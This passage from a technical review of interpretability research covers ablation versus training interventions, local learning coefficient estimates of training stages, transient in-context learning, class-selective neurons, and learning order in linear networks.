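Studies of songbirds show why a finished network can depend on a structure that it could have learned to do without. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region caused problems from which the birds recovered. Sudden silencing also disturbs the regions that receive signals from the silenced one. Ablating a component of a finished network is like silencing, because the other components have had no chance to adjust, whereas a network trained without a structure can adjust throughout training.

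An ablation can exaggerate a structure's role, while a training intervention can understate it. Şahin and colleagues' result suggests that a model can learn from examples without much copying, but an ordinary model may still use its induction heads for this.

Chen and colleagues' results are good evidence that something close to the grammar heads helps BERT learn grammar, but they don't show that BERT still relies on those heads at step 300,000. Removing the heads from an ordinary finished model would test that, but as Saphra warns, grammatical ability might drop only because other parts of the network had adjusted to the heads. A researcher could then continue training briefly with the heads still missing. If grammatical ability came back quickly, this would suggest that the network didn't need the heads, although it might also have learned a replacement.

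Unlike the previous experiments, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) doesn't require a new training run. It studies a stage in training when language models do worse than chance at indirect object identification, the task of choosing "Mary" over the repeated name "John". When performance is lowest, the components that write the repeated name already hurt performance, while the computation that later suppresses that name is still weak. The researchers transplant parameters from a later model into the earlier one to test whether a computation learned later can improve it.

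Successfully transplanting parameters from a later checkpoint into an earlier one would show that the later computation can repair the earlier model's failure. That is closer to a claim about how the model works than about how it learns. The transplanted parameters must also fit the rest of the earlier model, a problem Singh and colleagues met when they fixed weights. Using two checkpoints from the same run should make this easier, but a failed transplant could still mean only that the parts didn't match.

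## Stages found with the local learning coefficient

Chen and colleagues had to choose the grammar heads before suppressing them, and Singh and colleagues had to know the parts of the induction circuit before clamping any. Another group of researchers tries to find stages of training without choosing a structure first. At each checkpoint, they estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how complex the network's solution is, and they divide training at the points where the estimate levels off. They then look for what changed inside the network during each stage.

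Several of these researchers work at the research organisation Timaeus. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, call the approach developmental interpretability. Others use the term more broadly. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, applies it to any study of how mechanisms form, change and stabilise in training, which would include the work on grokking and induction heads.

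### Measuring complexity by volume

Suppose a network's weights are at a minimum of the loss, at least compared with nearby weights. Changing the weights slightly then raises the loss or leaves it the same. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of all the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau, Furman and colleagues define the LLC by how fast this volume shrinks as ε does:

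V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

Here c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (Some minima need an extra logarithmic factor, which leaves λ unchanged.) Simple cases are easy to check by hand:

- If the loss is w², it stays within ε for w between −√ε and √ε. This range has width 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- If the loss is w⁴, the range has width 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.
- If the loss is a sum of d squares, one for each of d weights, the low-loss region is a ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2.
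- A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ.

Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrows the range of w that keeps the loss below ε from 0.2 to 0.02 if the loss is w², but only from about 0.63 to 0.2 if it is w⁴. A lower λ means more nearby weight settings work almost as well. Each halving of ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the weights that precisely takes about λ more bits. Researchers therefore treat the LLC as a measure of complexity. It is roughly half the number of weights in use, with partly used weights counting for less.

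The LLC doesn't measure how steep the sides of the minimum are. The loss 100w² rises much faster than w², but its range has width 0.2ε^(1/2), so λ is still 1/2 and only c changes. Second derivatives at the minimum distinguish 100w² from w², but unlike the LLC, they don't distinguish w⁴ from a weight that has no effect, because they are zero for both.

### Why complexity might change in stages

The reason to expect stages comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many different weights can give the same function. It concerns Bayesian inference, where every setting of the weights has a probability that depends on how well it fits the data. After n examples, the theory scores the region around a solution by

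F ≈ n × L + λ × log n

where L is the solution's loss, and the region with the lowest F is the most probable.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one and an LLC 10 lower. With n = 1,000 samples, the extra loss counts 10 against the simple solution and the lower LLC counts 10 × ln 1,000 ≈ 69 for it, so the simple solution is more probable. At n = 100,000, these figures are 1,000 and 115, so the complex solution is more probable. The most probable solution therefore jumps to lower loss and higher complexity as n passes about 9,100.

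Gradient descent follows one path through the weights instead of comparing regions as Bayesian inference does, so treating training time like n is an analogy. Some evidence for the analogy comes from small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input), which changed abruptly from one encoding to another under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC.

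### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can compute the volume directly for millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ with random walks:

1. The walk starts at the checkpoint's weights, w*.
2. At each step, it moves slightly downhill on a random batch of data, moves back a little towards w*, and adds random noise.
3. The researchers average the loss over the walk and compare it with the loss at w*.

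The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss on the walk − loss at w*)

where n is the number of examples and β sets how strongly the loss, as opposed to the noise, governs the walk. If many nearby weights work well, the walk finds them easily, the average loss stays low, and the estimate is low. With the pull towards w* switched off, a long walk on the loss w² has an average loss of 1/(2nβ), which gives an estimate of exactly 1/2. On w⁴ the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

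Deep linear networks, which have layers but no nonlinear functions, provide a harder test because their exact learning coefficients are known. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that the estimates matched the known values in such networks with up to 100 million weights. This gives more confidence that the estimates are accurate in large networks than that they are accurate in transformers. *From Global to Local* (2025), which presents a benchmark for these sampling methods, notes that deep linear networks don't show the full range of degeneracy (ways to vary the weights with little effect on the loss) that other models can have.

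### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two transformers. One was a two-layer language model with no MLPs and about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned in-context linear regression. In this task, each prompt contains pairs (x, y), where x is a list of numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The network has to work out the weighting from the earlier pairs and predict the next y.

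For the language model, they ran 20 walks of 200 steps at each checkpoint, which took about 200 hours of GPU time in total. For the regression model, they ran 10 walks of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each. They smoothed the curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and drew a boundary wherever the slope was at or near zero.

| Model and steps | What changed | How they checked |
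|---|---|---|
| Language, 0 to 900 | Learned which token tends to follow the current one | Predictions came closest to the frequencies of token pairs near the end of this stage |
| Language, 900 to 6,500 | Began to use positions and learned common short phrases | Zeroing the position information began to raise the loss; loss on common phrases fell relative to ordinary text |
| Language, 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads grew stronger; the LLC fell | Attention to the preceding token in random sequences |
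| Language, 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed | Prefix matching in random sequences; the token-loss difference grew |
| Language, after 17,000 | Nothing significant found | |
| Regression, 0 to 1,000 | Learned to predict without using the examples | Average squared prediction fell to about 0.1 |
| Regression, 1,000 to 40,000 | Learned to use the examples | Loss on later examples fell relative to earlier ones |
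| Regression, 40,000 to 320,000 (two stages) | Got worse on unusually large inputs; the LLC fell | Loss on rescaled inputs; many weights in a normalisation layer went to zero |
| Regression, after 320,000 | Nothing significant found | |

Zeroing the position information, an ablation, gives better evidence than the head scores. It made almost no difference until the first boundary, so the network did not rely on positions before then. The head scores show only that certain attention patterns appeared. Hoogland and colleagues rely on earlier work on induction heads for the claim that these patterns produce in-context learning.

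They also trained each model with five random seeds. All five regression runs had the same five stages, and all five language runs had the same first four. The last language stage split further in three of the five runs. This is good evidence that the early boundaries don't come from noise in the estimates or chance events in a single run.

### What a boundary establishes

A boundary marks a point where the network's estimated complexity stopped rising or falling for a while. To connect it to a mechanism, researchers have to find a structure that changed at about the same time, and Hoogland and colleagues searched for these changes after they had drawn the boundaries. Three of the language model's boundaries are at 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps. Many things change in that part of training, so an unrelated change could easily have happened near one of them. Hoogland and colleagues describe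 their evidence as preliminary and leave open whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, which they say future work should test.

The stages also don't match structures one to one. Previous-token heads strengthened across two stages, and the heads that later formed the induction circuit had begun to connect in the stage before those two. In the regression model, the normalisation weights shrank across two stages. At about step 23,000, that model stopped improving on the later examples in a prompt but kept improving on the early ones. No stage boundary falls at that step.

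A one-layer language model is another awkward case. Like the two-layer model, it came closest to the token-pair frequencies and began to use positions at step 900. But this was its second boundary, because its LLC had also dropped between steps 400 and 900. The researchers did not closely investigate the cause of that drop.

Even a perfectly measured LLC would not identify the algorithm. For example, with two weights u and v, the losses u²v⁴ and (u² + v²)⁴ both have λ = 1/4, but their low-loss regions around zero have different shapes. The first region is a cross that stretches along both axes, and the second is a disc of radius ε^(1/8), whose area is proportional to ε^(1/4). Similarly, two mechanisms that need equally precise weights would have the same LLC, and a plateau would be about as probable under one as under the other. By the odds rule, the plateau would then not be evidence for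 either mechanism over the other.

The LLC could help distinguish candidate mechanisms that differ in complexity. If networks known to use the Clock algorithm reliably had a different LLC from otherwise similar networks known to use the Pizza algorithm, a new network's LLC would be evidence about its algorithm.

A more realistic use of the LLC curve is to show researchers where to look. It can reveal a change nobody expected, including one that barely affects the loss, whereas restricted loss requires someone to understand the mechanism first.

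### One head at a time

Wang and colleagues refined the method to study individual parts of a network. They estimated the LLC of one attention head by letting the random walk change only that head's weights. They could also measure how complex the head is with respect to a different kind of text, such as computer code, by computing the loss on that text.

They applied this to the same kind of two-layer language model. When they grouped the heads by the shape of their LLC curves over training, the groups matched the types they had assigned from the heads' behaviour, such as previous-token heads and induction heads. Second-layer heads with higher final LLC values tended to have memorised more multigrams, which are common sequences of three or four tokens that need not be adjacent, while heads with lower values tended to follow simple rules.

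But low values went with both induction and bracket matching, so these two different computations could not have been distinguished by the final value alone. The match with the shapes of the curves is more impressive, since similar curves require similar development over the whole of training, but the types of these heads were already known. A stronger test would be to predict the types of heads in a new network from their curves and then check the predictions by ablation.

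The model had two induction heads whose final LLCs were nearly identical on ordinary text, but on code one had a much higher LLC. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code, then looked at the examples where ablating each head did the most damage. The results supported the prediction, since the damage from ablating the head with the higher LLC on code was concentrated on repeated punctuation and special characters.

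Training history contributed more directly to the researchers' discovery of a multigram circuit. They estimated each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. During training, this LLC fell sharply for several first-layer heads, although ablations suggested that the heads were still mainly predicting multigrams. The researchers suspected that these heads had stopped storing simple sequences and started passing information to the second layer.

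The researchers tested this with a second-layer head that matches brackets. They replaced the first-layer heads' activations with averages, but only where the bracket head reads them. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting when they expected, but made little difference on unnested brackets by the end of training. The experiment shows that the bracket head depends on the earlier heads for nested brackets. It would have worked without any checkpoints, but the checkpoints gave the researchers a reason to try it.

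### Susceptibilities

*Structural Inference* (2025) uses susceptibilities to interpret small language models. In physics, a susceptibility is the rate at which a system's average state responds to a small change in conditions, such as a weak magnetic field. For a network, the change can be a slight shift in the data, such as a little more code, and the average is taken over the weights that the random walk visits.

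Suppose φ is some quantity that depends on one head's weights, and the shift changes the loss from L to L + hΔ, where h is small. The average of φ then changes at the rate

−nβ × Cov(φ, Δ)

where the covariance, Cov(φ, Δ), is positive if φ and Δ tend to be high at the same sampled weights. Researchers can therefore estimate the response from one set of walks, without training the network again on the shifted data.

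*Patterning* (2026) continues this line of work and cites a study of susceptibility clusters in language models. Susceptibilities describe a head in more detail than the LLC does, because they capture its response to each kind of data separately. They could still fail to distinguish two heads that respond to the same data but process it differently.

### A general solution that gives way

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used the trade-off between loss and complexity to explain why some networks learn a general method and then abandon it. They trained transformers on the regression task, but drew the hidden weightings from a fixed set of M. A network can then solve the task either by estimating the weighting from the examples alone, a method called ridge regression, or by memorising the M weightings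 and working out which one fits.

For example, suppose x is a single number, the only possible weightings are 1 and 3, and the noise has variance 0.125, as in the paper. A prompt contains x = 1 and y = 2.5. Ridge regression estimates the weighting as 2.5/(1 + 0.125) ≈ 2.2. The memorising method assigns nearly all the probability to 3 and estimates 3.0. It does better than ridge regression on the training distribution but would do badly on a new weighting of 2.

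With up to 128 weightings, the finished networks behaved like the memorising method, and with 362 or more they behaved like ridge regression. Networks trained on 16 to 128 weightings did both in turn. Their loss on new weightings fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as they specialised. Carroll and colleagues explain this as follows:

- **Few weightings:** memorising them has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, so the network goes straight to it.
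- **An intermediate number:** memorising has a lower loss but a higher LLC, so the network approaches ridge regression first and leaves it later.
- **Many weightings:** memorising has only a slightly lower loss and a much higher LLC, so the network stays with ridge regression.

They then measured the LLCs of the finished networks. The memorising networks' LLC rose with the number of weightings and passed the ridge networks' LLC at about the point where the general solution began to appear temporarily. This supports the explanation, because the two values could have crossed somewhere else or not at all.

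However, the test is indirect because all the LLC estimates come from the end of training, when a network trained on 64 weightings had already specialised. The researchers had to assume that its earlier ridge solution was about as complex as the solution in networks trained on many more weightings. Unexpectedly, the memorising networks' LLC also stopped rising once there were more than 32 weightings, which might mean that they had not fully learned the memorising method.

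The theory also predicts that networks should always stop using ridge regression eventually, since memorising has a lower loss for any finite set of weightings. But the networks trained on 362 or more weightings never stopped using it. The researchers suggest that these networks may have lacked capacity or training time, become less able to change, or differed from Bayesian inference in some deeper way. Their trade-off also doesn't cover grokking, where the network moves to a simpler solution.

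Testing a finished network on new weightings shows only which method its behaviour resembles. Carroll and colleagues say it is unclear whether their transformers faithfully follow either method on all inputs, and suggest using mechanistic interpretability to find out.

### Trouble with the estimates

The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, but a network in the middle of training is rarely at one. The random walk might then drift towards lower loss, and the estimate could even be negative. Hoogland and colleagues reply that their estimates were stable as long as the pull towards the starting weights was strong enough. They also cite Lau and colleagues, who recovered the correct values for weights that gradient descent had found, though this evidence applies better to the end of training than to the middle. Hoogland and colleagues call it an open problem why the method works away from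 a minimum.

According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the strength of the pull, γ, should let the walk cover the whole of the current minimum without reaching others nearby. If γ is too small, the walk can escape to a better solution. Steps that are too small leave the estimate unfinished, and a gradient term that is too large makes it explode. Settings that work on the final checkpoint may fail on earlier ones, so Hoogland and colleagues searched a grid of settings and also checked some earlier checkpoints.

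A strong pull has a subtler effect, which a single weight is enough to show. If the loss is aw², the exact estimate is nβa/(2nβa + γ), which is 1/2 only when γ is negligible. Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to about 21.7 for their language model, and their appendix gives γ as 100 in the text but 200 in a table. The estimate depends on both a and γ:

| Loss | True LLC | Estimate, γ = 100 | Estimate, γ = 200 |
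|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 100w² | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The LLC itself doesn't depend on steepness, but its estimate does, so the estimate can rise during training merely because shallow directions become steeper. Results from Hoogland and colleagues partly address this concern. In the regression model, measures of steepness sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the estimated LLC and revealed only one of the four boundaries. But those measures mostly reflect the steepest directions, and the distortion is worst in the shallow ones.

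Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee accurate LLC values for transformers. They expect only the order to be right, so that a head with a higher estimate has a higher true LLC. A correct order is enough to locate the curve's peaks and troughs, but not a boundary where the curve levels off partway up, because a distortion that preserves the order can still flatten a slope or hide a plateau. These boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau.

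*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes another measure of local volume that needs only a few samples and avoids the pull, which the paper calls ad hoc. This measure can also define volume by how much the network's outputs change, so the weights need not be at a minimum of the loss. If researchers computed both measures on the same checkpoints, a boundary that appeared in only one of them would probably reflect the method more than the network.

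## Mechanisms that fade, change role or fall out of use

Some of Carroll and colleagues' transformers approached a general method, ridge regression, and later gave it up for memorised answers. Anyone who had studied only the middle checkpoints would have described a mechanism that the finished networks no longer used. A mechanism that forms during training and doesn't simply stay in use can have one of four fates:

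- It disappears, which makes it a transient mechanism.
- It remains, but the network no longer relies on it.
- It takes on a new role.
- The network no longer relies on it, but other parts have adjusted to its presence, so removing it still does damage.

| Fate of the mechanism | Ablating it in the finished network | Ablating it at every checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| It disappeared | Nothing left to ablate | Damage for a while, then none |
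| It remains, unused | Little damage | Damage early in training, little later |
| It took on a new role | Damage | Damage throughout, but to different abilities |
| It is unused but entangled | Damage | Damage throughout, as if it were still in use |

Ablating a structure at each checkpoint can show whether the network once needed it or whether it never did anything. To detect a change of role, researchers also have to test more than one of the network's abilities. A leftover structure that is entangled with parts still in use can look like a working mechanism at every checkpoint, so identifying it requires a different kind of experiment.

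### Neurons that respond to one class

Some neurons in image classifiers respond much more strongly to one class of image than to the others. Researchers hoped these class-selective neurons would show directly what a network was doing. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) attribute part of this interest to a few influential examples, such as a neuron in a text-prediction network that responded to sentiment.

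They measure selectivity by comparing a neuron's average activation for its top class, μ_top, with its average for all other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_top − μ_rest) / (μ_top + μ_rest)

A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. A neuron that responds twice as strongly to its top class as to the rest scores 1/3.

Ablations soon cast doubt on the importance of these neurons. In classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. The correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428, and it came mostly from the early layers. But ablating one neuron at a time can miss a job that several neurons share. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via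 Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports that removing the ten neurons most informative about a given class from one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, reduced the network's probability of detecting that class by more than 40% on average.

Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to *learn* selective neurons, so Leavitt and Morcos changed the training instead, using

loss = ordinary loss − α × average selectivity

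so that a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

In a ResNet18 classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet, penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Rewarding selectivity with a positive α reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%.

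The networks could have avoided the penalty by spreading the same selectivity across combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched each network for the combination with the highest selectivity, and this maximum also fell as the penalty grew.

The claim that ordinary selectivity hurts performance rests on ResNet18 alone. In ResNet20, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 made no difference to accuracy, and cutting it to about a twentieth lowered accuracy by about 2%. In a third network, a fivefold cut lowered accuracy by 0.5%. All three networks needed little of the selectivity they learned. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for anyone trying to understand how a network functions.

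### When in training selective neurons matter

It was still unclear why networks learn selectivity at all. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity over 90 epochs of training in ResNet-50, which has four modules in sequence. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first fifth of the first epoch. In the first three modules, it fell again within a few epochs and settled at a lower level. In the last module, it stayed high, as expected so close to the output.

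At various epochs, the researchers removed more and more neurons from a module, starting with the most selective, and compared this with removing neurons in random order. In the first and third modules, losing the selective neurons did more damage early in training than later. This pattern was less clear in the second module. The damage from random removal hardly changed during training.

In all three modules, removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch, including the earliest. Selective neurons mattered more at the start than later, which resembles a mechanism falling out of use, but the network never depended on them more than on its other neurons.

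Ranadive and colleagues also applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three modules, at a strength of α = −20:

| When the penalty was on | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start of training | Much lower, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| From any of epochs 1 to 5 onwards | About the same as without a penalty |
| For the first four epochs only | Lower at first, but recovered by about epoch 20 |

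They conclude that selective neurons are essential in the first epoch and that those in the finished network are left over from that period. The last row is evidence against "essential", because a network that couldn't form these neurons at the usual time caught up anyway. It may have formed them once the penalty was gone, in which case the network needs them at some point but not in the first epoch.

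The penalty may also have disrupted early learning in other ways. At α = −20, an average selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, while guessing evenly among 1,000 classes gives a loss of only about 6.9. Setting α = −1 made little difference. A useful control would apply an equally strong penalty to some unrelated property from the start.

The run with the brief penalty could also test whether the selective neurons in a finished network are left over from the first epoch. If they are, a network that couldn't form them during that epoch should end up with fewer. If it ends up with just as many, something later in training produces them.

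This study doesn't show that selective neurons damage performance, although Biderman and colleagues write that it explains why they do. A leftover mechanism can be harmless, and the networks with a penalty from epoch 5 onwards did slightly worse than ordinary ones.

Still, the finished network has neurons in its early layers that are easy to interpret but contribute little to its answers. Ablation is enough to show this small contribution, and the training record suggests why the neurons are there.

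### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning disappeared while the training loss was still falling. They trained 12-layer transformers on 20 images each of 1,600 handwritten characters. A prompt had eight labeled images, followed by a query image that the network had to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query.

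Each character kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore copy the label from a matching image in the prompt, which is in-context learning, or store every character's label in its weights, which the researchers call in-weights learning. They tested for each:

- **In-context learning:** they relabelled the characters in each prompt as 0 or 1 at random, so stored labels were useless.
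- **In-weights learning:** they left the query's character out of the examples, so there was nothing to copy.

Accuracy on the in-context test rose, peaked and declined until the ability was gone. Accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so in-context learning had looked permanent. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

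The researchers saw the decline at every depth they tried, and also when they replaced the images with token embeddings from the LLaMA language models. Using more characters or a wider network slowed it. Penalising large weights stopped it for as long as they trained, although too strong a penalty brought it back. They infer that copying from the prompt takes smaller weights than storing all the labels. In Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, a general solution replaces memorisation because weight decay favours smaller weights. In these experiments the general solution came first, and memorisation replaced it when there was no penalty on large weights.

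These results come from a synthetic task with two random seeds per experiment. The researchers did not test large language models, but they suggest that the many rare words in natural language might delay the decline in those models. If so, a language model that has shown no decline so far could still show one later in training.

### The heads that stayed

Judged by behaviour, in-context learning had disappeared from these networks. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline in two-layer transformers without MLPs and found that half of the mechanism remained. Their prompts had only two labelled images before the query, one of them showing the query's character.

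The strategy that took over also uses the prompt. The network finds the label in the prompt that it has learned to associate with the query's character, and copies it. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning. They could tell the two strategies apart by swapping labels. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y had 25, but the test prompt shows X with 25 and Y with 24, and the query is X. Copying the matching image's label gives 25, while the later strategy gives 24. The networks mostly gave the first kind of answer early in training and the second kind at the end. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

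Each strategy takes two steps:

1. Layer 1 adds a record to each label's position. Early in training, its heads attend to the previous token, so the record describes the image next to the label. Later they attend to the label itself, and the researchers believe the record then describes the character that the label stands for.
2. In layer 2, induction heads match the query to these records and copy the label at the position that matches.

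Only the first step changed. When the researchers replaced each checkpoint's second layer and output weights with those of the finished network, the checkpoint's behaviour barely changed, except at the very beginning of training. When they froze the first layer at a given checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing.

The swapped labels therefore show that the second-layer heads had taken on a new role. Ablating these heads would probably lower ordinary accuracy at any checkpoint after they formed, so someone who measured only that would wrongly conclude that a single mechanism had stayed in use.

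The finished network also needed its first layer, since removing that layer's effect on the second layer's keys cut accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%, where chance is 50%. But a one-layer transformer can learn the later strategy by itself, so this network depends on more than the strategy requires.

### Why a temporary strategy forms at all

The two strategies compete for the first layer, but they share the second, so learning one can help the other. Singh and colleagues tested this by training networks on data where labels changed from prompt to prompt, so that only in-context learning could work. Networks trained from scratch got stuck on a long plateau, but networks learned quickly when the researchers fixed their second layer to weights from the end of an ordinary training run.

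Those weights might have kept traces of the in-context learning from earlier in that run, so the researchers took second layers from a network trained only on prompts where in-context learning was useless. These also worked, but only when taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Before that they had presumably not developed enough, and afterwards they were probably too specialised.

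A small mathematical model captures the interaction:

L = (E₁ + 0.1) × E₂ + 0.1 × ‖ad‖²

Here a stands for the first-layer part of in-context learning and d for the first-layer part of the later strategy. E₁ is the error in the product abc and E₂ the error in dbc, so both strategies share b and c. The last term penalizes having a and d at once. If in-context learning becomes perfect, E₁ is 0 but the extra 0.1 still leaves some loss. If the later strategy becomes perfect and a shrinks to zero, no loss remains. In the simulation, d was eight times as long as a so that it would learn more slowly, and in-context learning formed first and then faded.

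The researchers chose the model's numbers to produce this result, so the match is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from their prediction that in-context learning should last without the 0.1 next to E₁. They thought its lasting disadvantage in the real networks might come from having to match two different images of the same character, so they made the matching image identical to the query, and in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network with this change, though the ordinary 12-layer network had not fully lost it by the end of training either.

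There are hints of similar changes in real language models, such as the Pythia heads that started as induction heads and became function-vector heads. Biderman and colleagues present induction heads as a success for research on training, but they also cite the finding that in-context learning can be limited to an early stage of training. Watching the heads form shows that they mattered at that point, but finding out whether they still matter requires testing the finished model.

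### Three circuits in succession

A network can replace its mechanism more than once. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on prompts with four labelled items and a query. There were three tasks, each with its own way of assigning labels to items, and every prompt used one of them. The query's own label was not there to copy, so the network had to work out which task the examples came from. With one attention head per layer, it went through three phases:

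| Phase | Accuracy | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | The query attends to itself | The query attends to itself |
| 2 | About 75% | The query attends to the labels in the prompt | The query attends to itself |
| 3 | 100% | Each label attends to its item | The query attends to the labels |

In phase 1, the network ignores the examples and guesses among the labels that the query could have in the three tasks. In phase 2, it uses the labels in the prompt but not which item each belongs to. The labels alone can improve accuracy considerably. In a simpler version with two tasks, eight classes and eight labels, where no label appears twice in a prompt, the query has two possible labels, one for each task. If one of them is in the prompt, it belongs to another item, so the query's label must be the other one. The prompt contains four of the seven incorrect labels, so the network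 can rule out the wrong candidate four times in seven, and otherwise it guesses. Its expected accuracy is 4/7 + 3/7 × 1/2, or about 79%, compared with 50% from guessing alone.

The researchers trained networks with 8, 16 and 32 classes that could use only the phase 2 attention pattern, and their accuracies almost exactly matched this calculation. As expected, accuracy on prompts with labels shuffled among the examples also rose during phase 2.

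This evidence supports an account of a mechanism unusually well, but that account would still be wrong about the finished network. In phase 2, the first layer's head attended to the labels. By the end of training, the second layer's head did this instead, and the first layer's head linked items with labels.

With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly and no longer showed the phases. One head settled into a pattern like phase 1. The other's pattern resembled phase 2 around step 30,000 and ended up close to phase 3. A smooth accuracy curve therefore doesn't rule out a change of mechanism.

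The evidence for phases 1 and 3 is mostly that attention patterns changed when accuracy jumped, and the task is again small and synthetic. Minegishi and colleagues also examined GPT2-XL, a language model with 48 layers, on prompts asking it to classify the sentiment of short texts. Labels attended to their texts most in the earlier layers, and the query attended to the labels more in later ones, as in phase 3. But the researchers had only the finished model, so this doesn't show that GPT2-XL went through the other phases.

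### Leftovers that still do damage when removed

None of these experiments clearly demonstrates an unused but entangled mechanism. Saphra raises the possibility for BERT's grammar heads in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, suggesting that such heads could become part of subnetworks that generate and cancel noise.

Suppose a head once chose between singular and plural verbs and still adds 5 to the score for a plural verb whenever the subject is plural. A later component, which detects plural subjects independently, now subtracts 5. The two cancel out, and the model uses another mechanism to choose the verb. If the head is removed, the later component still subtracts 5, so the model starts getting plural sentences wrong. Overwriting the head's activation with its value from a singular sentence has the same effect. Both experiments would suggest, incorrectly, that the model relies on the head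 to choose the verb.

Removing the head and the later component together would reveal the mistake, because the model would then do as well as before. Checkpoints could help identify which later component to remove. If the head fell out of use in this way, some later component's output should have grown over training until it offset the head's signal, while the model's accuracy on plural sentences held steady.

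## Learning order as a guide to the mechanism

Even without checkpoints of a particular network, a researcher may know how similar networks usually learn. If they nearly always learn simple patterns before complex ones, an explanation that relies on a complex pattern is less likely to be true of a network early in training, even before anyone has examined its internals. Researchers call the tendency to learn simpler functions first simplicity bias, but they don't all mean the same thing by "simple". In the clearest case, the order depends on how strong a pattern is in the data.

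### The order in a linear network

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives the exact order of learning for a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions. In such a network, the relation between inputs and outputs splits into separate patterns. Suppose the inputs are living things and the outputs are their features. One pattern might separate animals from plants, which differ in many features, and another might separate robins from sparrows, which differ in few. A pattern's strength s is how strongly inputs and outputs are correlated along it in the training data.

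For a single pattern, let a be the weight into the hidden layer and b the weight out of it. The network's version of the pattern has size u = ab, and training reduces (s − ab)². With time in units set by the learning rate, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

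While u is small, it grows at a rate of about 2s times its own size, so strong patterns grow faster. Growth slows as u approaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which reaches half its final height at

t = (1/2s) × ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

where u₀ is the starting size. With u₀ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 gets halfway at ln(399)/8 ≈ 0.75, and a pattern of strength 1 at ln(99)/2 ≈ 2.30. At time 0.75, the weaker pattern has reached only about 4% of its final size. Anyone given a checkpoint from that moment could guess, without opening it, that the network relied on the stronger pattern.

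This order depends on having two layers. In a linear network with one layer of weights, the size w of each pattern changes at the rate s − w, so patterns of strength 4 and 1 both reach half their final size at a time of about 0.7. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the two networks end up computing the same function, so the final function alone doesn't determine the order.

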